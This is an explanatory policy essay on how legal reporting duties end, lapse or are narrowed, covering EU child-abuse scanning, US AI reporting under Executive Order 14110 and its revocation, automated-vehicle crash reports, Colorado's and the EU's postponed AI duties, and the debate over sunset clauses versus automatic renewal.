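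Two gaps in EU law affected the same activity but had very different results. Some email and messaging companies voluntarily scan messages for images of child sexual abuse and report what they find. In December 2020, a broader legal definition brought these services under EU rules on the privacy of communications. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) explains that companies could no longer rely on general data protection law for the scanning. The EU adopted a temporary exemption in July 2021.

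Reports of child sexual abuse from EU accounts fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks during this first gap, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of such abuse. Much of the fall may be because Facebook, by far the largest source of reports worldwide, stopped scanning messages in the EU. Google, Microsoft and some others continued.

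The exemption was due to end in 2024, but the EU extended it to April 3, 2026. The European Parliament then voted against another extension, and the exemption lapsed. IWF's *'Irresponsible failure'* (2026) attributes the vote to some lawmakers' privacy concerns. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, had expressed grave concern, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Germany's federal police warned of a drastic drop in tips.

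The drop in tips that the German police had predicted didn't happen, at least in the first months. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, obtained figures showing that the police still received more than 10,000 tips a month. The number had fallen slightly, but the police said it often fluctuated and that they had found no specific link to the lapse. Meister writes for netzpolitik.org, a news site critical of the scanning, but the figures came from the police.

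The second gap lasted 17 weeks, compared with more than seven months for the first, but the 58 percent fall had taken only 18 weeks, so length alone is unlikely to explain the different results. A more important difference is that Meta, Facebook's owner, kept scanning during the second gap, as did Google, Microsoft and Snap. Meister reports that they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. By 2026 they had also had five years to get used to scanning under the exemption, and had publicly urged lawmakers to keep it.

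The comparison is limited because the 58 percent covers the whole EU, while Meister's figures cover one country and only the first part of the gap. Tips are also an imperfect measure of how well the system protects children, since only a little more than half of those the German police received concerned anything criminal.

The exemption came with its own reporting duty, and its lapse may have done more harm to reporting. A company that relied on the exemption had to publish a yearly report on its scanning, including how much data it processed, how many cases it found and how often its technology was wrong. The 2026 regulation contains a similar duty, but only for scanning within the regulation's scope. From April to July, companies could scan on other grounds without having to publish such a report. Parliament's vote against the exemption was a victory for privacy advocates, but for four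 months it also removed some of the safeguards on scanning that continued.

The renewed exemption lasts until April 3, 2028. It is narrower than the old one because it leaves out encrypted messaging services, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) reported.

### Reports that Congress stopped requiring

Congress has also ended reporting duties in bulk. By the 1990s, agencies owed it so many reports that legislators doubted anyone read most of them. The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 repealed some of these duties by name. For the regular reports on a long list that the Clerk of the House had compiled in 1993, the duties would end in December 1999 unless Congress exempted them. The act also required the president to list the reports he considered wasteful, but a report could lose its legal basis without appearing on his list.

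As the date approached, Congress moved it to May 15, 2000, and legislators used the extra months to keep reports they wanted. One was the federal courts' annual count of wiretaps. On May 2, President Clinton signed a law that continued the report and added a count of how often investigators ran into encryption.

The Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy missed the deadline, so the legal duty to write it ended in May 2000. The Federal Reserve still sent the next report in July, and its chairman, Alan Greenspan, testified to Congress as usual. Congress restored the duty that December. No report was skipped, because Congress, the press and financial markets were waiting for it, and the Federal Reserve had good reason not to look secretive.

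Less famous reports had no such audience. The legal requirements to write them ended together in May 2000, without a separate vote on each. An agency could still write such a report, but it no longer had to find the staff for it. The US Code still contains the original wording of many of these requirements, followed by a note that the requirement has ended, so a reader who misses the note may think the report is still due.

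Some of the lost reports probably had little value, since the act was meant to eliminate useless ones. But its method favored reports that someone noticed before they lapsed. A report on a rare danger might go unread for years and still be important when the danger arrived.

### What renewal can and cannot restore

The table compares what happened after each lapse. The outcomes depended more on who could continue the work than on how important it was.

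| Law | What stopped at once | What continued | What renewal could restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical security | Inspections, watchlist checks and compulsory reports on chemicals | Security that companies chose to pay for, and some voluntary help from CISA | Legal powers, but not the missed inspections or experienced staff |
| Cyber threat sharing | Legal protection | Much of the sharing, as far as participants could tell | The protection, including for the time of the lapse |
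| Hospital reporting | The duty to report | Voluntary reporting through the same system | Later reports, but not a complete record of the missing months |
| EU scanning | The exemption and its reporting duty | Scanning by at least four large companies | The exemption, in a narrower form |
| Reports to Congress | The legal duty for every report not rescued in time | Reports with a strong audience, such as the Federal Reserve's | The duty, if someone noticed that it had ended |

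Work that needs the government's authority or information stops the day the law lapses. After the 2023 lapse, officials were still at work but no longer had the legal authority to do this part of their job. Even willing companies couldn't replace them, because they couldn't inspect one another's plants or search a secret watchlist.

Work that people can do for themselves may continue for a while, especially if they expect the law to return. Halcyon and the large technology companies kept going through gaps of weeks or months, but we can infer little from this about what companies would do if a lapse lasted several years. Large firms with many lawyers can also more easily find another legal basis for their work, so a lapse may discourage newer and smaller participants more.

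Congress can repair some of the damage by changing the law retroactively. That worked for companies that had shared information about cyber threats, because they had lost only a legal protection. But a retroactive change can't replace the chemical plant inspections missed in 2023. Even properly collected data are easy to lose after a program ends, because nobody has a duty to keep them usable. The June 2026 AI draft had a similar weakness, because its rule on keeping audit records would have lapsed along with the audits.

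If that draft had become law and then lapsed, AI companies would probably have stopped doing some of what it required sooner than others. Companies with business customers might have kept publishing their risk frameworks, for the same reasons some disclose information voluntarily now. They could also have kept hiring outside auditors, but the government would have lost its power to license those auditors or order an extra audit.

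Incident reports would have been more likely to stop. The draft kept them confidential, so a company would have gained no public credit for filing one, and it might have feared a lawsuit if the contents leaked. Many companies would still have investigated incidents for their own use. But the agency could no longer have counted on hearing from several companies about the same kind of failure, and a later renewal would have filled the gap only if those companies had kept their records.

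## AI reporting duties that were ended, narrowed or postponed

Chemical plant inspections and compulsory hospital reports stopped when the rules for them expired, but governments have so far ended or weakened AI reporting duties by other means. President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting order, a road safety agency narrowed its own reporting order, and lawmakers in Colorado and the European Union postponed duties before any company had to comply.

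### The 2023 executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which assigned AI tasks to much of the federal government. One section gave the government its first broad right to information from companies building the most capable models. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports from these companies within 90 days.

The order, as published in the Federal Register (2023), covered "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could be very good at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. A company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

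- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept the weights safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that could copy themselves. This section did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help make a weapon had no result to report.

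The duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold also used in later state and federal texts. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. The Commerce Department could change both thresholds without a new order.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, even if they trained no models themselves. If a cluster could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations per second, its owner had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The government could therefore have learned where companies were able to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, even if one of them failed to report its training.

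Biden also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. He based this on a law about national emergencies rather than the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law on supplying the military that he used for the duties on developers and cluster owners.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September it proposed replacing the survey with regular reports. The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) describes the process.

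Four times a year, a company would have emailed the bureau a notice of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to answer any request for clarification.

After filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The bureau could then have told whether a company had nothing to report or had missed a filing. It could have treated a missing email as a violation for almost two years after the company's last large training run.

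The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that the rule would take all the new respondents together about 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would have averaged about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less computing power than the threshold, so most of the reports would have concerned models that companies were still planning.

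The public knows very little about the reports that the government received. The bureau confirmed collecting information through the January survey, but its proposal did not identify the companies or describe their answers. The Defense Production Act keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. Companies had good reason to want confidentiality, since a list of security measures could help a thief. But outsiders could not tell whether the reports had revealed anything important, so supporters of the duty had no evidence from its first year to defend it with.

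### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through a single order that cancelled many of Biden's orders. The note in Counsel Stack, an online copy of the US Code, lists it as item (ggg) among the revoked orders.

The quarterly rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies. Even if Commerce had completed the rule by the end of that year, companies would have owed only one notice, on January 15, before Trump revoked the order on January 20. A final rule might have outlasted the order, because an agency usually needs another rulemaking to repeal one.

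The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left the legal power to collect them. The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The new administration could have sent AI companies the same survey a week later, but the order no longer required it to, and Congress had never created a separate duty.

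Officials chose to stop in this case even though they had the authority to continue, whereas those overseeing chemical plants had lost that authority. Removing an end date therefore could not have prevented this.

### The expiry date underneath the order

Biden's order had no end date, but the Defense Production Act, on which it was based, did. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that the act has always had a sunset clause. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress has reauthorized it at least 53 times, with an average of less than a year and a half between renewals.

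Congress has let the act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. If Trump had kept the AI reporting requirement, a quarterly notice would have been due on October 15, 2025, during the second lapse, when the government had lost its power to demand the information. A company could have argued that it owed nothing that quarter.

The power to demand information expires because it is not among the few sections exempt from the sunset clause, according to the copy published by PolicyRisk. The law firm Haynes Boone explained that during the 2025 lapse agencies could not place new contracts that took priority over a supplier's other orders, although work on existing contracts could continue. That exception helped the military more than it would have helped an AI reporting program, which depends on a new demand for information every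 quarter.

In December 2025 Congress used the annual defense authorization law to move the Defense Production Act's end date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. The act still seems to be in force, presumably under another extension, because the administration has continued to use it since that date. On October 8, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Later that month Trump invoked the act to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In November, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the Bureau of Industry and Security would survey about 500 manufacturers about 3D printing, and the bureau has long relied on the act for such surveys.

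If so, a president could restore the AI reports with a new order and a new survey. As with Biden's order, a later president could revoke it, or Congress could let the underlying act lapse during a dispute over something else, such as oil or military supplies, in which AI might hardly come up. Companies would have little warning of either.

### What reaches the government now

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that brought back some federal scrutiny of new models but created no duty to report. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to develop a secret test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before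 they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not allow these provisions to be used to create a mandatory license.

The table compares what companies had to tell the federal government under the 2023 order with what it can obtain through the 2026 order.

| Subject | Under the 2023 order | Under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs | Companies had to report them | No duty, though a developer may ask whether a model in development is covered |
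| Security of training and weights | Companies had to report it | No duty |
| Red-team results | Companies had to report the tests they had run, including on biological weapons | No duty, though officials can test cyber abilities themselves if a developer gives them access |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report location and capacity | No duty |
| Use of the model before release | No right of access | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
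| Software flaws | No specific duty to report flaws that a model found | Voluntary sharing through a new clearinghouse led by the Treasury |

The newer arrangement could give officials better evidence about cyberattack risks, because officials with access to a model can run their own tests rather than rely on what a company found and chose to include in a red-team report. NIST already had agreements to receive major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results.

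The government now has a right to much less information on most other subjects. The 2026 order focuses on cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The government would also learn about models later. Under the quarterly proposal, companies would have announced large training runs up to six months ahead. A 30-day review comes when the model is nearly ready, and a company that has already planned its launch will be reluctant to make major changes.

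The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find some dangers. Federal officials can also read what companies publish under the state frontier laws, but incident reports under those laws go to state offices.

The White House has kept the framework secret, so it is difficult to check how the reviews work. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to discuss a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration finalized the framework that month but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White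 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

Companies may also find it hard to refuse. In late June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. The wider launch followed on July 9. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

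If that's right, the government may be getting most of the cooperation it wants. But that cooperation depends on companies' fear of what the current administration might do. A future administration could lose interest and let the reviews stop without revoking anything, and because the framework is secret, outsiders might not notice.

### Whether a report would have prevented the Fable 5 surprise

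Companies had a recent reason to fear the administration. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it for everyone. Forlini reports that the restriction also took Mythos 5 off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned.

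The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the government was "apparently caught by surprise" and noted that people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability behind the decision was. He objected mainly that officials had to improvise with powers Congress had not designed for AI, and that Anthropic got no fair process. He argued for a federal statute.

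The voluntary reviews could not have helped, because Trump had ordered them only a week before the launch and the framework was not due until August. If Biden's reporting duty had survived, it would have been more than two years old by then.

Anthropic very probably used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. If it did, and if Commerce had finished the 2024 rule, Anthropic would have listed any recent or planned training run in its notice of April 15, 2026, if not earlier. If the bureau had sent its questions the same day, the answers would have been due by May 15, 25 days before the launch. They would have included any red-team results on finding and exploiting software flaws, and would have gone to the bureau that also administers export controls.

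The duty would probably have given the right officials an early, written account of what the model could do. That might not have changed much, because the April announcement of the first Mythos model had already alerted senior officials to its hacking abilities.

The reports would have mattered more if they had described the vulnerability that led to the ban. Whether they could have done so depends on when Anthropic learned of it. If its testers had found it by May, Anthropic would have had to include the result in its answers. If someone found it only after the launch, no earlier report could have included it, and the next quarterly notice was not due until July 15. The May answers could also have described a version that Anthropic later changed, since companies often adjust safeguards until just before release.

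Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what Anthropic told the government privately. NIST's agreement with the company may have given some officials access to the model before its release. If so, one office might have known about the model's risks while the officials who ordered the ban did not, and another report might also have gone unread.

A report also wouldn't have given the government a better way to respond, because neither Biden's order nor the 2024 proposal let Commerce delay a release over what a company had reported. Officials who read a worrying answer in May could have asked Anthropic for changes, which might have been enough. If Anthropic had refused, they would have had to look for another legal power, as they did in June. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would provide one.

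The revoked duty would therefore have made a surprise less likely, mainly by giving officials a few more weeks to ask questions. It is much less certain that the duty would have prevented the ban. The case for such reports is stronger for models that companies have not yet announced, because officials have few other ways to learn about those models' dangerous abilities in advance.

### Narrower crash reports from automated vehicles

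A regulator can also narrow a reporting duty without ending it. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated features. The order covers cars that drive themselves and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, that can steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

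The agency issued the order under its power to investigate safety defects. Like Biden's AI order, it needed no vote in Congress, and the agency can amend it without one. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the requirement. Tesla opposed the requirement and had reported far more driver-assistance crashes than any other company, partly because it had so many cars with these systems on the road and collected data from them automatically, while some competitors might not hear of a crash unless a customer complained.

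The agency kept the order but relaxed it in April 2025, effective that June. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. A crash involving a driver-assistance system no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed. Companies can also leave out self-driving car crashes that cause less than $1,000 of property damage and meet none of the other reporting criteria.

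Some of these changes are defensible, because a company may know little on the first day after a crash and reports about scratched bumpers take time away from serious cases. The exclusion of towed vehicles is harder to defend. A crash that disables a car without hurting anyone can still reveal a software fault, and a similar fault could kill someone at a higher speed.

The change also makes the data harder to compare over time. Suppose a company reported 100 driver-assistance crashes in a year, 30 of them only because a vehicle was towed. If the same crashes happened the next year under the new rules, the company would report 70. The 30 percent drop would come entirely from the new rules. Analysts can correct for this by removing the same kind of crash from the older figures, but they can't recover data on the newer crashes that companies no longer report.

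Narrowing a reporting duty attracts less attention than revoking it. The agency still publishes crash data, so the duty seems intact to anyone who does not compare the two versions of the order. Narrowing is also easier to reverse, because companies still have to file reports and the agency still has the staff and systems to receive them. Restoring the dropped categories later would be easier than rebuilding a program that has closed.

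### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado postponed its AI duties and then repealed them before any company had to comply. The state's 2024 AI Act covered businesses that used "high-risk" AI for important decisions about, for example, jobs, housing and health care. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) lists the main obligations: businesses would have had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact every year, inform consumers and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. They would also have had to report any such discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

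Governor Jared Polis had reservations about the act from the start, and industry strongly opposed it. A state task force recommended clarifying it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators moved the effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise the act, but they failed to pass a revision in a special session in August 2025.

Federal opposition added to the pressure in December 2025, when Trump signed an order that singled out Colorado's law. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) claims that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to stop the law, and the Justice Department joined the case. On May 14, less than seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado repealed it and enacted a replacement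 that starts on January 1, 2027.

The original act had no sunset clause, but it produced no compulsory reports in its two years on the books because its requirements had not taken effect. During that time, opponents could argue against duties whose costs companies could estimate but whose benefits nobody had yet seen. Had the act been in force, it would have generated at least some assessments and reports, which supporters could have used to answer predictions about the cost.

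The delay may still have led to a better law. If legislators had let a badly drafted act take effect, companies would have spent money on paperwork the state later abandoned. But the public will have waited more than two and a half years from the first act to the start of the second, and legislators could postpone the new date too.

### Postponement in the European Union

The EU also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI but kept the Act itself. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. They apply to AI used in areas such as hiring, education and border control. Companies that sell the systems must document how they work, register many of them in an EU database and report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days.

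In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under its proposal, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Lawmakers dropped this condition and made the December date the fixed start. Companies therefore know when to be ready, but the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

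The delay is 16 months, but it will affect some systems for much longer. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities get a longer deadline instead of a permanent exemption. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have been covered under the original date. Under the new date, its maker may never have to register it or report an incident, as long as the design stays much the same.

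The postponement also leaves less evidence for the act's scheduled reviews. The Commission's first report on whether to widen the high-risk categories was originally due in August 2028, two years after the duties were supposed to begin. If that deadline stays the same, the Commission will have only eight months of experience with the duties.

This delay does not apply to makers of general-purpose models, whose duties began in August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

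## The argument over sunsets and automatic renewal

Biden's reporting order and Colorado's first AI Act had no end dates, and neither lasted. A duty can end without a sunset clause, but adding one gives it another way to end. Americans have disagreed for more than two centuries about whether that risk is worth taking, and James Madison argued both sides. In the First Congress, he successfully pushed for an end date on a tax on imports because he thought a permanent revenue law went against republican principles. In 1790, after Thomas Jefferson had suggested that all laws should expire within a generation, Madison warned him of "the most violent struggles" as each end date approached.

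Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, made the main modern case for end dates, and Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replied to it. Their positions overlap. Gersen favors temporary laws mainly where lawmakers face a new risk and great uncertainty. Kysar wants a presumption against temporary laws but would relax it for emergencies and experiments. A rule about frontier AI could fit either exception.

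### Learning from a first attempt

Lawmakers usually know more about a problem when a law comes up for renewal than they did when they passed it. Gersen compares temporary laws to venture capital, in which investors release money in stages and can abandon a project at set points. For example, a legislature might require incident reports within 72 hours and find after two years that most early reports are wrong. The law's end date would give the legislature an occasion to change the 72-hour deadline.

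Gersen also thinks temporary laws limit the damage from panic. People tend to overestimate a risk that is new or easy to picture, and legislators may be unable to resist demands to act. If the law expires, legislators can decide again once people are calmer.

Kysar replies that people often underreact too. They dismiss evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, tolerate dangers they already live with and give too much weight to immediate costs. American lawmakers, for example, fought for decades over lead, asbestos and cigarettes. This objection is serious for AI reporting because companies bear the cost every year, while the main benefit may be a single warning of a rare danger. If the alarm over Mythos in 2026 was excessive, an end date would help correct the mistake. But if officials were finally noticing a real danger, the vote on renewal could come after they had stopped worrying about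 it.

Better information is useful only if legislators act on it. Gersen admits that Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. As of 2007, Gersen knew of no comprehensive study of renewals and concluded only that their quality varied greatly.

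A company can also distort the evidence about a temporary law by doing less to comply than it would if the law were permanent. Gersen warns that if compliance is costly and renewal looks unlikely, firms may change so little that legislators see few benefits and let a law expire that would have worked if permanent. An AI company that owed incident reports for only three years might have a few employees write them by hand instead of building a system to detect incidents. The reports would miss more incidents, and opponents of renewal could point out how little they contained.

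Kysar argues that Congress can learn without putting end dates in laws, because it can amend permanent ones. She cites the 1993 ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, which Congress lifted in 2008 after scientists agreed that such travel posed little health risk. But the ban lasted 15 years, and AI companies release new models every few months.

### Winning votes for a contested law

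A temporary law is usually easier to pass, because its opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. Gersen divides the political effort a law requires into enacting it and defending it afterwards. An end date reduces the effort of enactment but adds a fight over renewal. Opponents of a short-lived law also have less reason to seek early repeal, since they can wait for it to expire. A temporary law may therefore take more or less effort overall than a permanent one.

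The most practical argument for a sunset on AI reporting may be that supporters who can't win votes for a permanent duty might still win them for a temporary one, and even a few years of reports could be useful. However, the FRONTIER Act attracted sponsors from both parties without an end date, so a bill may not need a sunset to get bipartisan sponsors, though it could still need one to pass.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supports sunsets but concedes that legislators may promise a later review to win over reluctant colleagues, then make the law permanent without a proper one. Frazier suggests that the law should state how legislators will judge it and that university researchers could evaluate it before the vote on whether to keep it. This would improve on Utah's extension, which came without such an evaluation. But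 outside researchers would struggle to evaluate a system of confidential incident reports unless the law gave them access.

### How quickly AI rules go out of date

Supporters of sunsets for technology laws often argue that technology changes faster than legislatures can. In *Issa's Plan to Hold Back the Flood of Internet Regulation* (2012), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that every new technology law expire 18 months to two years after enactment. He chose that period because computers' processing power was then doubling about every 18 months. Legislators could reenact a law they still considered sensible. Thierer also wanted them to reopen all existing technology laws.

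Frazier has proposed a similar term for AI, offering this model wording in a commentary for The Fulcrum, a news site about democracy: "This law expires in two years unless renewed."

Such short terms leave little time for oversight. The June 2026 draft gave large developers up to a year to retain their first auditor, so a two-year limit could have left only one year of audits, and an 18-month limit only six months.

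*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) partly addresses this problem by adding a sunrise clause, which delays a law until specified conditions are met, such as the agency having enough experts to judge the reports. It argues that audits and disclosures create only "the appearance of oversight" if the government cannot evaluate them. A sunrise clause would work well with a sunset only if the law's term began when the reporting duty did. If the term began at enactment, time spent hiring experts would shorten the period in which they had reports to evaluate.

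The same article gives an example of an AI rule going out of date. Several bills set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, to pick out the few most powerful models, but Dickinson and Frazier expected many more models to pass those thresholds. That is a good reason to revise the thresholds regularly, but a weaker reason to end the duties attached to them, because the government still has reasons to want to know about a stolen model when the average model is larger.

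Frazier's own example of an outdated rule also supports amending rules rather than letting them expire. American truck drivers who stop on the road must set out warning triangles. This makes little sense for a driverless truck, because a company might have to pay someone to ride along just to place them. Frazier describes a better rule that would let driverless trucks use warning lights instead. That would update the method while keeping the duty to warn other drivers, whereas a sunset would put both at risk.

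Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who studies temporary and experimental laws, makes a more limited case in *The Innovation State* (2015). She recommends sunset clauses, sunrise clauses, and experimental regulations for fast-moving innovations. But she favors experimenting when regulators are unsure which rules are best, and excludes cases where the doubt is about risks to public health or safety. Her argument therefore applies better to a dispute over the format of an AI report than to one over whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

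An article in Lawfare makes a related criticism of state AI laws such as California's SB 53. States often call their laws experiments, but a law without an end date tends to stay in force whatever the results. The criticism is fair, but an experiment also needs a question and data, and when the law being tested is a reporting requirement, letting it expire cuts off much of the data.

Some of these writers would prefer no new AI statute. Dickinson and Frazier want to rely mainly on courts, which can apply old rules on negligence or defamation to new facts and bring out evidence during lawsuits. But courts usually need an injured person who knows whom to sue, so an attempted theft of a model's weights might never reach a courtroom. The government would then learn of it only if someone reported it.

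Thierer would temporarily restrict the states' power to regulate AI. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period" before new AI rules. The moratorium the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have lasted ten years, at least five times as long as the term Thierer had once proposed for technology laws. Thierer's testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) suggested that Congress could try again, but accepted that it might consider federal transparency requirements at the same time.

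Opponents doubt that Congress would fill the gap. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer on the New York State Senate's website, argues that almost no lasting federal AI law would take the place of state laws. During a learning period without reporting duties, legislators would also have to learn mostly from what companies chose to disclose.

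### Repeated lobbying and uncertain investment

Each end date gives lobbyists new work and legislators something to bargain with. Kysar's evidence comes mainly from temporary tax breaks, which Congress has renewed repeatedly. She quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why the tax breaks weren't permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making a research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead.

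Gersen doubts that temporary laws always produce more lobbying. An interest group should spend less on lobbying for a law that lasts two years than for one that lasts twenty, so total spending may not rise. Lobbyists who must return also have a reason to tell the truth, since legislators can punish them later for lying. Kysar answers that frequent contact may instead lead legislators to side with the lobbyists.

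Companies lobby to keep the tax breaks that benefit them, so the danger is that a bad one survives. AI reporting carries the opposite risk, because companies that must file reports usually want the requirement to lapse, and their lobbying could end a useful one.

End dates also make planning harder. In its 2007 annual report, General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision was due to expire, although Congress had extended it all four times before. An AI company deciding how much to spend on reporting systems has even less evidence to plan with, because a new law has no history of renewals.

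Agencies face the same uncertainty. Bullock argues that the federal government needs to start building AI expertise now, because it can't do so within days or months during a crisis. A specialist may be reluctant to leave a well-paid job for an office whose powers will end in three years. A permanent law doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it can be repealed, as Colorado's act was after businesses had prepared for it. But an end date guarantees that the question of whether to continue the law will come up.

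### Letting a duty continue when nobody acts

Automatic renewal would still set a date for reconsidering the law, but the reporting duty would continue if nobody acted. Many of Kysar's arguments about permanent laws also support automatic renewal, though she did not write about it.

The main argument for automatic renewal is that a missed vote is weak evidence of whether a reporting requirement is useful. Section 702 lapsed even though the president and leading members of both parties wanted some form of renewal. If an AI reporting law lapsed the same way, the public could lose information because of a dispute about surveillance or a presidential appointment. Kysar cites the judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who objected that sunsets merely transfer the advantage of inertia from a law's supporters to its opponents. Automatic renewal would return that advantage to the supporters.

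The more rules have end dates, the greater the danger that some will expire through inaction. Broughel's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* describes a US Department of Health and Human Services regulation that would have set end dates for most of the department's rules. A rule would have expired if the department didn't assess it in time, so useful rules could have ended because staff were busy. The Biden administration withdrew the regulation in 2022, before it took effect.

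Defenders of sunsets may answer that good habits can survive an expired law. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) presents temporary law as a kind of nudge, which still leaves people free to choose. People may keep doing something mainly out of habit, and a short period of compulsion could be enough to change that. Ayres (2014) suggests that temporary rules might bring out information without the long-term burden of permanent ones. Some AI companies might keep reporting after a requirement lapses, but AI21 Labs dropped some of its voluntary disclosures within a year.

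Another objection is that reviews may achieve nothing if the law continues anyway. Frazier notes that nine federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 but changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 percent of the time. This suggests that officials who take reviews seriously can improve a rule without the threat of expiry. It doesn't prove that agencies dropped their bad rules, because clarifying a sentence is much easier than ending a program.

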